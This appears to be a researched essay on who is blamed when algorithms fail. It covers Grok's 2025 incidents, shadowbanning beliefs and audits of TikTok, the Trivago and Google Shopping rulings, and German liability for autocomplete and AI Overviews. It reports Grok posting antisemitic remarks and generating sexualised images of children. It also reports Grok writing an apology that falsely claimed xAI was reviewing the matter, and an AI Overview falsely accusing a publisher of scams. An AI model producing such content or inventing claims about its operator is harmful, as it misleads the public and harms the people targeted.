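|---|---|---|
| February | Grok could not name Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation | A new employee, formerly at OpenAI, had changed the instructions |
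| 15 May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers | Somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions |
| 9 July | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Musk said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" |
| 11–12 July | The same posts | A code update had given Grok outdated instructions |

xAI published its May explanation after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It gave the time of the change, about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, and said that the change had told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that somebody had "circumvented" its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and add further checks. It also promised a team that would watch Grok's answers around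 the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reported.

xAI did not say who had made the change. On its account, Grok had not malfunctioned, because it was following an instruction that a person had written. xAI's defence therefore depends on the word "unauthorized". If a senior person ordered the change, the company did it deliberately. If a junior employee acted alone, the company failed to control access to a public system, three months after a similar failure. Platformer points out that Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa himself, which is a reason to ask who was responsible but not evidence that he was.

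Reporters also quoted Grok's output on the cause. A SpaceDaily article included both xAI's statement and a Grok reply to a user that said its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. The reply was close to what xAI admitted. But as Platformer warned, chatbots make things up, so such an answer is not evidence of what happened inside the company.

The July failure began with a deliberate change by xAI. Over the 4 July weekend, the company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* adds that the instruction applied only to well-substantiated claims, and that xAI removed it on 8 July, the day of the antisemitic posts. That night, a notice on Grok's account said xAI was deleting the posts and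 had acted to ban hate speech.

Musk's remark about users the next day was partly right, since NPR found that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok into some of its worst answers. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that other Nazi references appeared without such prompting. Users had also baited Tay into praising Hitler in 2016, so by 2025 any company releasing a chatbot on the same platform could foresee that users would try again.

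xAI's full apology came on the night of 11 July. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had changed code "upstream" of Grok, which means software that prepares the material the model receives. For 16 hours, this code had fed Grok instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the text and watched what changed. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the three passages they identified. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

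xAI blamed specific instructions given to Grok, which is much more informative than blaming a "technical glitch" because outsiders can read the instructions and judge whether they would have produced the posts. But somebody at xAI had written them. xAI said that Grok had received them through an "unintended action", according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but this doesn't explain why anybody wanted them in the first place. The passages xAI blamed also differed from the instruction that NPR had linked to the posts, though both may have contributed.

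xAI stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", so it didn't use the computer as a scapegoat in the way Nissenbaum worried people would. It had released Grok 4 two days before the apology, which gave it a commercial reason to protect the new model's reputation and blame the software around it. A lender that buys its scoring model from another company doesn't have that reason to protect the model.

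### An apology that xAI did not make

On 28 December 2025 Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request, and other users were producing similar images. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* printed two replies that Grok then generated for users on X. One user had asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and the reply contained an expression of deep regret, a reference to "a failure in safeguards" as the cause, and the statement that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". Another user had asked for a "defiant non-apology", and that reply described the image as "just pixels" and included the line that anyone who objected should "maybe log off".

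Many news outlets reported only Grok's apology. *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) lists local NBC and CBS stations, Newsweek, The Guardian and others that either said Grok had apologised or quoted its apology. Reuters ran a headline in which Grok blamed "safeguard lapses" for the images. According to Techdirt, Reuters later changed the headline and added better reporting.

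Reporters found almost no official comment from xAI. On 2 January, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that it could not reach xAI, and that the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk contained no official acknowledgement. Even so, the article began by saying that Grok had "admitted" to generating the images. On 6 January, Lorenz wrote that xAI's only official response was "Legacy media lies," an automatic reply to press emails.

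The most misleading part of Grok's note was its claim that xAI was conducting a review. These reporters found nobody at xAI who had said so, yet a reader could reasonably have concluded that the company had admitted a fault and was fixing it. Days after the note, according to Techdirt, the magazine Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok published in under five minutes.

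xAI had made this mistake easier. In July it had posted its real apology from Grok's own account, where the chatbot's answers also appear. Maginative (2025) had to explain to readers that the July posts seemed to be an official statement from the company. In the same period, the account replied to a critic that "MechaHitler was a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated", and a reader had no easy way to tell whether a person had written that.

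NewsNation ran the headline *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* after the July statement. The headline did little harm, because xAI had apologised and the article said so in its first sentence. Similar headlines six months later were false. Casey Newton, the journalist who founded Platformer, told Lorenz he had some sympathy for reporters who had asked the company for comment and were left with only Grok's reply. They could still have reported that a user had requested the apology.

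Lorenz argues that describing Grok as a person helps technology companies because it makes it seem that somebody has taken responsibility when nobody has. This is a plausible case of misattribution, but she offers no evidence that readers blamed xAI any less. Some of the headlines she quotes named the owner, beginning with "Musk's AI chatbot" or "Elon Musk's AI chatbot".

### What companies know at first

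Companies can fairly answer some of this criticism. Some faults really are technical, as when TikTok users mistook an outage for censorship. Companies also have to respond before they know much about what went wrong. xAI took more than three days to trace the July posts to particular instructions, and Musk's explanation on the second day was incomplete. Facebook restored the Castile video within about an hour, and its spokesperson may have known little more than that at the time.

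A vague first statement is therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding something. It matters more whether the company explains the failure once it has investigated. xAI did so in July, though its explanation had gaps. Facebook had said it restored the Castile video as soon as it could investigate, so it presumably learned something about the cause, but it did not tell the reporters who asked.

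Companies may also do more than they announce. Popchanovska and colleagues note that companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and new monitoring only in internal documents, so the 112 design changes that Xiao and colleagues found are probably an undercount. Some repairs are finished only after the press has lost interest. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article for each incident, generally the first in the database. An article published on the day of Grok's antisemitic posts, for example, would not contain Musk's explanation or xAI's.

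More seriously, all these researchers studied failures that became public. Richards and colleagues warn that the press favours surprising or controversial cases, and that almost all the reports in their database are in English. Companies in such cases are under unusual pressure and face reporters who doubt them. If a bank tells a customer that its system made an error and she believes it, she has no reason to call a newspaper, and the case never reaches a database. Public cases therefore probably include too many excuses that failed, which would make blaming the machine look less effective than it is. Researchers would need companies' complaint records to find the excuses that worked.

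## What users believe about hidden posts, and what audits found

When a post disappears or nobody sees it, the platform often gives the user no explanation, or one too vague to use. The user then has to work out whether software, a moderator or the company's politics was responsible. Researchers use the term "folk theory" for a user's informal explanation of how a platform works.

### How people explain a missing post

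*What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019) analysed 380 reports that users sent to Onlinecensorship.org, an advocacy project, between November 2015 and August 2017. The users had lost posts or accounts, mostly on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and only half were confident that they understood what the platform had done.

| What the user reported | Users | Share |
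|---|---|---|
| Offered a theory about the platform's motives | 214 | 56% |
| Did not know which content had caused the decision | 108 | 28% |
| Suspected a political motive | 96 | 25% |
| Believed that an algorithm or other automatic process was involved | 50 | 13% |
| Suspected a shadowban or some other undisclosed restriction | 17 | 4% |

About twice as many users suspected politics as mentioned automation. Those who mentioned automation often thought people were exploiting it. A Syrian activist, for example, believed that supporters of President Assad were reporting posts in bulk to trigger automatic deletion.

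Users could read political motives into vague notices. Facebook told an Australian who ran a page with many contributors that one post contained "malicious or misleading content", but didn't say which one. The owner guessed that the post was about either authoritarianism in American politics or China's plans for a global power grid, and concluded that the ban was political censorship.

Users with opposite politics concluded that Facebook's moderators were biased. One conservative user thought Facebook had hired young people who could not tell personal offence from real offence, while another user suspected male moderators hostile to feminists. Facebook can hardly have had both biases as a general policy, although individual moderators may have made mistakes in both directions.

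Some users checked whether their posts were hidden. The owner of an organic farm shop, who had criticised Hillary Clinton and brands that used genetically modified ingredients, viewed the shop's Twitter account through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. Some tweets appeared there but not in an ordinary browser. Suzor and colleagues could not verify this, but thought Twitter had most likely withheld the tweets in certain countries. If so, the restriction was real, but the owner could still only guess at the reason for it.

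These people chose to report their cases and probably felt more wronged than most, so the figures do not describe users in general. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) also drew its 519 participants from people who had experienced moderation. They often blamed biased moderators and outside influence. West recommends that platforms use moderation to teach people the rules instead of only punishing them.

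Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender and sexual minorities for *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*. All had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Most of their theories explained why a platform had removed something that followed its rules, or how the rules were biased against people like them.

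"Platform spirit" is a user's sense of what a platform is for, based on its public statements and how it behaves. Mayworm and colleagues found that it both shapes folk theories and depends on them. When a removal seemed connected to their identity, users formed a low opinion of the platform. They then developed a theory that fitted this opinion, and the theory reinforced it. Some people changed their wording to get past the software, and others used the platform less or left.

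A theory that forms this way can still be correct. Mayworm and colleagues suggest that platforms should use such theories to look for faults, since people a system treats badly may notice errors its engineers missed. But interviews with people who all disputed a removal cannot show how often they were right.

### Guessing from a fall in views

Nearly one in ten American social media users believe that a platform has shadowbanned them, according to *Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022). *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), which reviews this research, reports that these users most often concluded this from a drop in engagement (44 percent) or a check from a second account (42 percent).

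A drop in a post's views does not identify the cause, because a penalty, a breakdown or a lack of interest can all lower views. Checking from a second account does not identify it either, because the platform personalises what each account sees and may show the two accounts different posts.

Activists on both sides of the American abortion debate distrust the platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* reports that anti-abortion activists often take a sudden drop in engagement as a sign that the platform has acted against them for ideological reasons. Some of their fellow activists had been permanently banned, which makes a hidden ban more believable but isn't evidence that any particular fall in views was deliberate.

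### When the platform denies it

In 2018 Instagram told reporters that shadowbanning was not real. Adam Mosseri, its head, later said that "shadowbanning is not a thing" and that nobody was guaranteed a place on Explore, the page where users discover new accounts. Yet Instagram did hide recent posts under certain hashtags and stopped users from finding some posts that broke its policies. Influencers had noticed that their posts were missing from hashtag searches. After the denial, some of them stopped believing in shadowbans, while others no longer trusted what Instagram said.

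Cotter (2023) calls this "black box gaslighting" in *“Shadowbanning is not a thing”*, which draws on interviews with 17 influencers and on their online discussions. Gaslighting means manipulating people into doubting their own perceptions. Cotter argues that users assume a platform knows its own algorithms best, so its denial can make them doubt what they have observed and make their criticism seem uninformed. The system's secrecy already makes it hard to hold the company to account, and a denial makes it harder because critics must first persuade people that there is anything to explain.

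The dispute is partly about words. Nicholas observes that platforms deny shadowbanning by defining it narrowly. YouTube and Facebook call the ways they limit posts' reach "borderline content" policies, though Gillespie finds the critics' terms "shadowbanning" and "suppression" more compelling. A company can therefore truthfully deny shadowbanning while limiting a post's reach in another way that has the same effect on its author.

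Cotter's idea explains how a misleading denial works, but it doesn't help anyone recognise one, because a company that has not hidden a post will also deny hiding it, and the user may be just as sure of what she saw. She is best placed to see that her views fell, but the company knows more about what its software did. Cotter accepts that platforms have only part of the truth, and so do users. *Platform gaslighting*, a later study, extends the argument to creators who lost accounts after malicious users reported them. It describes how both automated replies and staff dismissed the creators' complaints.

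### Telling users that a machine decided

If a platform says that an AI system moderated a comment, users might hold the company less responsible. Marie Ozanne and colleagues at Cornell University tested a related question, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*. They told nearly 400 participants that they would be trying out a new social network for sharing pictures of food. Over two days, each participant saw a clearly or ambiguously harassing comment from one user to another, though both users were programs. The site said that other users had moderated the comment, said that an AI had, or didn't say who had.

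When the comment was ambiguous, participants were more inclined to question the AI's decision and the accountability of the system. When it was clearly harassment, they trusted the decision about equally whoever had made it. Researchers at Penn State found that trust was higher when people thought about the accuracy and objectivity of machines, and lower when someone reminded them that machines cannot make subjective decisions.

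An AI label can therefore make a debatable decision look worse, which fits Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's finding that consumers are harsher on a brand when its algorithm fails at a subjective task. However, "accountability" in the Cornell experiment meant whether the system seemed to act in the interest of all users. Participants who doubted the AI might have blamed the network's owner or nobody. They also saw somebody else's comment moderated, not their own. To find out whether the label changes whom people blame, researchers would have to remove a participant's own post and then ask separately about the software, the moderators and the company.

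The surveys suggest that people tend to blame software when a decision looks clumsy or when opponents could have triggered it with false reports. They tend to blame politics when the post was political, the platform gave no usable reason and they can think of a motive. No experiment has tested this pattern directly, but it would explain why people whose posts were removed are less forgiving than the participants in the AeonTech studies, who knew when a program had made the decision. People whose posts were removed may not know this, so they can suspect a person with a motive.

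### TikTok in January 2026

TikTok's change of ownership in January 2026 gave users an obvious reason to suspect a political motive for hiding posts. On 22 January the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, completed the transfer of its American business to a joint venture with a majority of American owners. A federal law had required TikTok to distance itself from ByteDance. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) lists the main new investors as the cloud computing company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX. Larry Ellison, who runs Oracle, is an ally of President Trump. ByteDance kept a minority stake and ownership of the recommendation algorithm, which Oracle was to supervise.

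On 24 January federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, where an immigration agent had killed another American, Renee Good, earlier that month. TikTok broke down early the next day. Over the following days, users reported that videos about the shootings would not upload or had no views. One creator told PBS that his followers in the United States could not see his video about Good's death. Others could not send private messages containing the name of Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender whose connection to Trump had troubled the administration for months. Many users concluded that the new owners were censoring the app on Trump's behalf.

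TikTok blamed a power failure at an American data centre, which had caused what it called a "major infrastructure issue". According to Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), the company said that uploads were slow or failed and that creators temporarily saw zero views even on videos that people had watched. Oracle, which is an investor in TikTok and so not an independent source, confirmed that one of its data centres had lost power because of the weather.

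Other evidence supported the companies. A large winter storm had cut power across much of the eastern and southern United States, and Microsoft's online services also had outages. Reason (2026) found creators with zero views who had posted about HIV or being ill. It also pointed out that Pretti died just before the breakdown, so many of the videos people were trying to post that weekend were about him. An outage that affected videos on every subject would still have produced thousands of complaints about videos of Minneapolis.

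The creator on PBS also could not have told whether American servers had failed or the American owners had suppressed the video, because American followers would be unable to see it in either case. Suzor and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the mere existence of shadowbanning would lead users to interpret technical problems as targeted interference.

The suspicion had some effect on what people did. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that the average number of people deleting the app each day was 130 percent higher between 22 and 26 January than in the previous 30 days. But the average number of daily users still rose by 2 percent, so few of those who complained can have left for good.

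### What more than 100,000 videos showed

In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven other academics looked for censorship in TikTok's public data. They had viewing figures for more than 100,000 videos and tracked posts from 1 to 29 January that contained particular keywords. Some keywords concerned the shootings and immigration enforcement ("ice", "alex pretti", "renee good"), others were more broadly political ("trump", "epstein"), and two were non-political ("recipe", "oscar").

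Posts on all these topics fell almost to zero on 25 January, at about the time users began to report the outage. Posts about the shootings and immigration enforcement recovered about 24 hours later. Views of political and non-political videos also collapsed together and then began to recover.

The recipes matter because they show what happened to posts that nobody had a political reason to hide. Suppose that political videos normally get 600,000 views a day and recipe videos 400,000. In this invented example, an outage and a ban on political content would leave different traces:

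| What happened | Political views | Recipe views | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% |
| An outage stops 95% of all views | 30,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| The company halves political views | 300,000 | 400,000 | 43% |
| Both at once | 15,000 | 20,000 | 43% |

An outage reduces both totals without changing the political share, whereas suppression lowers that share even if it happens during an outage. The comparison is also valid despite the fault in TikTok's view counter, as long as it affected all topics equally. The timing is further evidence against a new policy. The fall came three days after the change of ownership and matched the outage to within hours, and a company that had decided to hide videos about Pretti would have had little reason to let them recover the next day.

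The academics judged all this from trend lines and did not report a statistical test, so they could have missed a modest difference between topics. They list several other things they could not rule out. If TikTok had hidden 200 posts out of 100,000, the total would have fallen by 0.2%, too little to notice on a graph. Keywords also cannot separate criticism of Trump from praise, so if TikTok had suppressed one and promoted the other, the total for "trump" might have stayed the same. The public data for each video doesn't show what any individual saw on the For You page, TikTok's main feed, so the academics could not directly test the complaint that political videos had vanished from it.

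They conclude that an outage is the more likely explanation, and that there is no systematic evidence that the platform changed under its new owners. They also worry about what they call the "Suspect's Dividend", in which a company that is accused of bias whatever it does has less to lose by actually being biased. That is plausible, but accusations can also lead to scrutiny that clears a company, and in this case they led to the academics' own study.

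### The "Epstein" messages and California's review

The analysis did not cover private messages because researchers have no access to them. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reports that some users who tried to send the name "Epstein" saw a notice that the message might break TikTok's guidelines and that TikTok had not sent it "to protect our community". A power failure explains this part of the complaint least well, since it would more naturally cause a delay or an error than a warning about the rules.

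However, reporters found that the block affected only some of the people who tried to send the name. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was investigating. A moderation filter could have malfunctioned after the outage, or an employee could have added the name to a list that applied to only some users. Anyone outside TikTok would need the filter's settings and change history to tell which explanation is right.

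On 26 January, before TikTok had finished investigating, the office of Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, announced a review and asked the state's Department of Justice to determine whether TikTok had broken California law. The office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed content critical of Trump but did not elaborate, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reports that the office later described its test to Politico, saying someone had sent a private message containing "Epstein" and received the warning.

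That test confirmed that TikTok was blocking some messages. It did not confirm that TikTok was suppressing criticism of the president, since a message only had to contain a name to be blocked, and it provided no evidence about videos. Like many users in the 2019 study, the governor's office had stated a motive after observing only an effect.

Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok’s Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* argues that California's review and the Texas and Florida laws restricting how platforms moderate posts all violate the platforms' constitutional right to decide what they publish. If that is correct, California could not have punished TikTok for political censorship even if there had been any, though users could still have blamed the company for it.

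Neither the governor nor the Department of Justice appears to have published a finding from the review by December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, gives the review's status as "under deliberation" and lists no step after the announcement. Californians who had heard that officials confirmed the censorship received neither a correction nor any evidence that it had happened.

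### An audit of political videos

In July 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay of New York University Abu Dhabi published a more formal audit, an outside test of a system based on its observed results. They asked whether TikTok gives one side of a political dispute fewer views than the other. Before collecting data, they chose 67 accounts with known positions on Trump, American immigration enforcement, or Israel and Palestine. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers and included parties, news outlets, commentators and independent creators.

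From 3 to 28 April, the researchers recorded the views, likes, comments, shares and saves of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings. They used votes from three language models to decide which videos were about one of the disputes. They then took each video's highest number of views per thousand followers and represented each account by the median across its videos.

They compared the two sides using Cliff's delta, which is based on pairing every account on one side with every account on the other. Delta is the share of pairs in which the first account scores higher, minus the share in which the second does. A delta of 0 means neither side tends to score higher, and 0.5 means one side scores higher in three quarters of the pairs. For the last two topics in this table, a positive number means pro-Trump or pro-Israel accounts scored higher.

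| Topic | Accounts | Views per follower: delta (95% interval) | Reactions per view: delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration enforcement | 11 | 0.07 (−0.67 to 0.73) | −0.13 (−0.80 to 0.60) |
| Trump | 31 | 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.49) | −0.51 (−0.82 to −0.15) |
| Israel and Palestine | 25 | 0.06 (−0.41 to 0.51) | −0.64 (−0.94 to −0.26) |

None of the differences in views was statistically significant. But viewers of anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos were clearly more likely to react, especially by saving or sharing them. Ibrahim and Girmay suggest that people may mistake an unusually engaged audience for a sign that a video is being suppressed. A creator whose viewers respond so strongly might well expect more viewers. The researchers admit, though, that a platform could also demote videos because they provoke strong reactions.

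The same data can seem to prove suppression if repeated readings of the same video are wrongly treated as independent observations. When Ibrahim and Girmay treated every hourly reading this way, as some earlier studies had treated every video, the gap in views between the two sides on Israel and Palestine became statistically significant, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁷. But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so the 173,050 readings of relevant videos held about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts.

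To show how misleading the test on hourly readings is, the researchers randomly assigned accounts to political sides 3,000 times, which removed any real political difference. That test still found a significant gap 95 percent of the time, while the test on accounts found one 4 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent expected by chance.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to opinion. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. Their videos were usually less than an hour old when tracking began, while the typical pro-Israel video was more than five days old. Anyone who compared only totals could have mistaken the effects of these differences for censorship.

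### How much the null result rules out

A finding of no difference is informative only if the study would probably have detected a real one. Ibrahim and Girmay calculated that their test had a 76 to 89 percent chance of detecting a delta of 0.6, and a 63 to 70 percent chance of detecting a delta of 0.5, which means that one side is ahead in three quarters of the pairs. The audit would therefore have missed a difference of that size about a third of the time.

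The researchers describe the result as evidence against "moderate-to-large" suppression, which slightly overstates it. By a common convention, a delta of about 0.33 is medium and 0.47 is large. The interval for Trump extends to 0.49 in the direction users complained about, so it does not rule out a medium disadvantage for his critics. After adjusting for followers and the age of each video, the researchers estimated that pro-Trump videos got more than twice as many views as anti-Trump ones. With so few accounts, that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22 on the most suitable test), but it gives anti-Trump creators little reassurance.

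The audit also provides little evidence about the January complaints, because it began more than two months later. Many of those complaints concerned immigration enforcement, but only 11 accounts posted relevant videos on the subject, and Ibrahim and Girmay do not draw conclusions from so few. They compared political opponents with each other, so they could not have detected an equal reduction in the reach of all political videos. The eight academics' comparison with recipes could reveal such a general reduction, but not one aimed at a single side.

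Evidence from other platforms is mixed. Ibrahim and Girmay cite Jaidka and colleagues (2023), who repeatedly tested some 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. They also cite Huszár and colleagues (2022), who found that Twitter's algorithm gave right-leaning content more reach in six of seven countries. Ibrahim also led another 2026 study, which reported that TikTok's recommendations had favoured Republican content during the 2024 American election. These findings don't contradict each other, because a platform can favour one party's content in its feed without shadowbanning anyone.

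### What would settle a complaint

The woman who wrote post B knows better than any auditor that her view count fell on a particular day, and she may be the first to notice. If many people who write in her dialect report the same drop, an engineer has good reason to test the model. But even many matching reports cannot show what caused the drop or whether the company intended it.

An auditor can find out whether posts in a user's dialect did worse than similar posts by accounts of the same size. A well-designed audit could also distinguish a general outage from a penalty on one group. The results would be evidence of a pattern across many posts, but the user still wouldn't know what happened to her own post. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that view counts also reflect both the platform's decisions and the audience's, and that only the platform's own logs can separate the two.

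With access to those logs, researchers could see whether a filter removed post B, what score the model gave it and how many people had the chance to see it. If the company cooperates, they can also change the feed for a random group of users and compare the results, as researchers did on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Huszár and colleagues could study the effect of Twitter's ranking system because the company had kept a random group of users out of it. Logs and experiments show what the software did, but an investigator needs emails, meeting notes and testimony to learn why somebody designed it that way.

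Users don't need all of this to challenge a decision. Suzor and colleagues recommend that a platform tell them which post it acted on, which rule the post broke, how the platform found it, and whether a person or a program decided. Instagram's Account Status page gives users some information of this kind. *Sexy jail and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole-dancing videos on Instagram and found that the page showed them when Instagram had detected a violation, but did little to help them avoid another violation or contest the decision.

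TikTok said in early 2026 that it had not changed its algorithm since the new investors took over. The data it gave researchers showed that an outage had affected recipe posts as much as political posts, but was not enough to test whether the algorithm had changed. Guinaudeau told NPR that the company "can say just about anything related to algorithm changes" because outsiders cannot verify it.

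## Search: court cases on who is responsible for results

A company that is sued may have to disclose its data, explain its ranking and defend its reasons before a judge, which TikTok did not have to do in January 2026. In two long search disputes, over hotel prices in Australia and shopping results in Europe, courts examined how a company had chosen to order its results. German courts now face a newer problem, because Google's software answers some searches with sentences that no person wrote.

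### Trivago's top offer

Trivago, a hotel comparison site in the Expedia Group, collects offers for the same hotel from booking sites and the hotel itself, then highlights one. It advertised in Australia that its site would quickly find people the cheapest rate. Travel Weekly reproduced a display from 1 April 2018 in which Trivago highlighted a deal at $299, although a cheaper one was listed under "More deals". Trivago also showed a higher price with a line through it, as if the user were saving the difference. According to Information Age, that higher price was often for a luxury room instead of the standard one on offer.

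Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Trivago in August 2018. Trivago's own data showed that it had highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8 percent of listings.

That figure doesn't show the reason, since a comparison site might rank a more expensive offer first because it includes breakfast or free cancellation. Trivago earned most of its money from booking sites, which paid it each time a user clicked on one of their offers. The law firm Ashurst reports that the fee a booking site agreed to pay per click was a significant factor in the algorithm's choice of top offer. Somebody at Trivago had therefore decided that payment would count, just as somebody at a social network decides how much a reshare counts.

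According to the ACCC, the Federal Court ruled in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and Trivago lost its appeal. In April 2022 Justice Mark Moshinsky ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. The New Daily (2022) reports that he found the conduct was intentional. Trivago admitted that between late 2016 and mid-2019 it had received about A$58 million in fees for clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. Moshinsky estimated that consumers had lost about A$30 million, and noted that Trivago had done nothing to make up for it.

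No employee had picked the $299 deal, and the judge did not need to find one who had. Trivago intended the algorithm to choose offers the way it did, and it had data on the results. Saying "the algorithm selected that offer" would have been true of each listing, but it would have done little to explain why two thirds of them were misleading.

The penalty was for misleading people, though, not for ranking by payment. A site that openly sold its top position might have broken no rule. As with the European Commission's fine over X's blue checkmark, the company was legally liable for only part of what a customer might object to.

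Trivago's users made a different mistake from TikTok's. They saw a highlighted price that looked like the result of an impartial search, with no outage or missing video to explain. RNZ (2022) reports that nearly 93 percent of clicks went to the top offer, and that about 57 million clicks went to a top offer that was not the cheapest. Some users may have had good reasons to choose it, and others may have clicked on whatever was most prominent. But those who relied on the advertising mistook a commercial decision for a fact about prices, and had no reason to blame anyone.

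### Google Shopping

In the years before 2017, people who searched Google for a product often saw results from Google's own comparison shopping service, which gathers offers from many online shops. SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024) reports that the European Commission ruled on this practice in June 2017. The Commission found that, in 13 European countries, Google had displayed its own service's results prominently on its general search pages and had treated rival comparison services less favourably.

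The Commission objected to the combination of two practices. Google displayed its own shopping results in a better position and a more attractive format. Its "adjustment algorithms", which lower the rank of certain kinds of site, also pushed rival comparison services down the results, but Google did not apply them to its own service. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results, where few people look.

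Google answered that it was improving the quality of its results. That is a plausible defence of either practice by itself, since users may like to see pictures and prices at the top of the page, and a search engine has good reason to demote sites that mostly repeat what other sites contain. It is a weaker defence of treating Google's own site differently from similar sites. If Google demotes a certain kind of site to protect users, it should have a reason for exempting its own site of that kind.

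Google's service was therefore a useful comparison, as recipe videos were in the study of TikTok's outage. One rival could fall in rank for many innocent reasons, including a bad website. A rule that lowers rivals but exempts the owner's service is harder to explain as an ordinary result, and it can be examined without guessing what an engineer was thinking.

Google also argued that the Commission had used the wrong legal test. It said the rivals were really asking for access to its results pages, so the Commission should have applied the strict rules on when a dominant company must share something with competitors. According to Mondaq, those rules require, among other things, that the access be indispensable to the competitor and that refusing it be likely to eliminate all competition in the market. The Commission would have had to prove much more under that test.

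The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the argument and dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024, as announced in its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024). The case was about Google both giving its own service better position and display and demoting its rivals. Google had not refused those rivals access, because they did appear in its results.

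Mondaq quotes the court's view that it is not unlawful "as a general rule" for companies to favour their own products, but that Google's conduct was discriminatory. According to ADVANT Beiten's *The implications of the GoogleShopping judgement*, the court concluded that Google's service owed its position to self-promotion and the systematic demotion of competitors, not to its own merits. A small search engine might be free to do the same, since the ruling concerns a company that dominates its market.

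### From links to suggestions

In both of those cases, the results led to pages that other people had written. Deciding who is responsible for a false statement is harder when the search engine's software produces some of the words. In Germany, a person or company whose rights are being violated can ask a court to stop whoever is causing the violation, called a *Störer* (disturber), without having to prove carelessness or intent. A direct disturber causes the violation itself, whereas an indirect one contributes to somebody else's and usually has narrower duties.

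Germany's highest court for civil cases, the Federal Court of Justice, applied these rules to Google's autocomplete in May 2013. When people typed a businessman's name into the search box, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud". The suggestions were based on what other users had searched for, so Google could say that its software only reflected their behaviour.

The judges disagreed. According to a later ruling by Munich Regional Court I (2026), which summarised their reasoning, Google did more than pass on information, because its program processed users' searches and formed combinations of words, which Google then offered as its suggestions. Google was therefore responsible for the suggestions in principle. But the judges did not expect it to check every suggestion beforehand. Normally, its duty to act began once it learned that a suggestion might violate somebody's rights.

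The 2013 ruling thus separated the question of whether the suggestions belonged to Google from the question of whether Google was at fault for them, which people often confuse. The suggestions were Google's even though no employee had written them, but Google had a good excuse for not catching a particular one until somebody complained about it.

In 2018 the same court was more lenient about ordinary lists of links. It reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that a general duty to check every page would threaten the engines' existence. A search engine also has no contact with the authors of most pages and cannot easily find out whether they are right. It therefore has to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first sight.

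### The publisher and the scam

On 20 January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's language model writes from pages it finds, appeared above the links. It began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consult a lawyer.

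The Overview had mixed up different companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business, which did not mention the publisher. A second search six days later produced a similar text. On 2 February, the publisher complained to Google, along with a subsidiary that the Overview had also named. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

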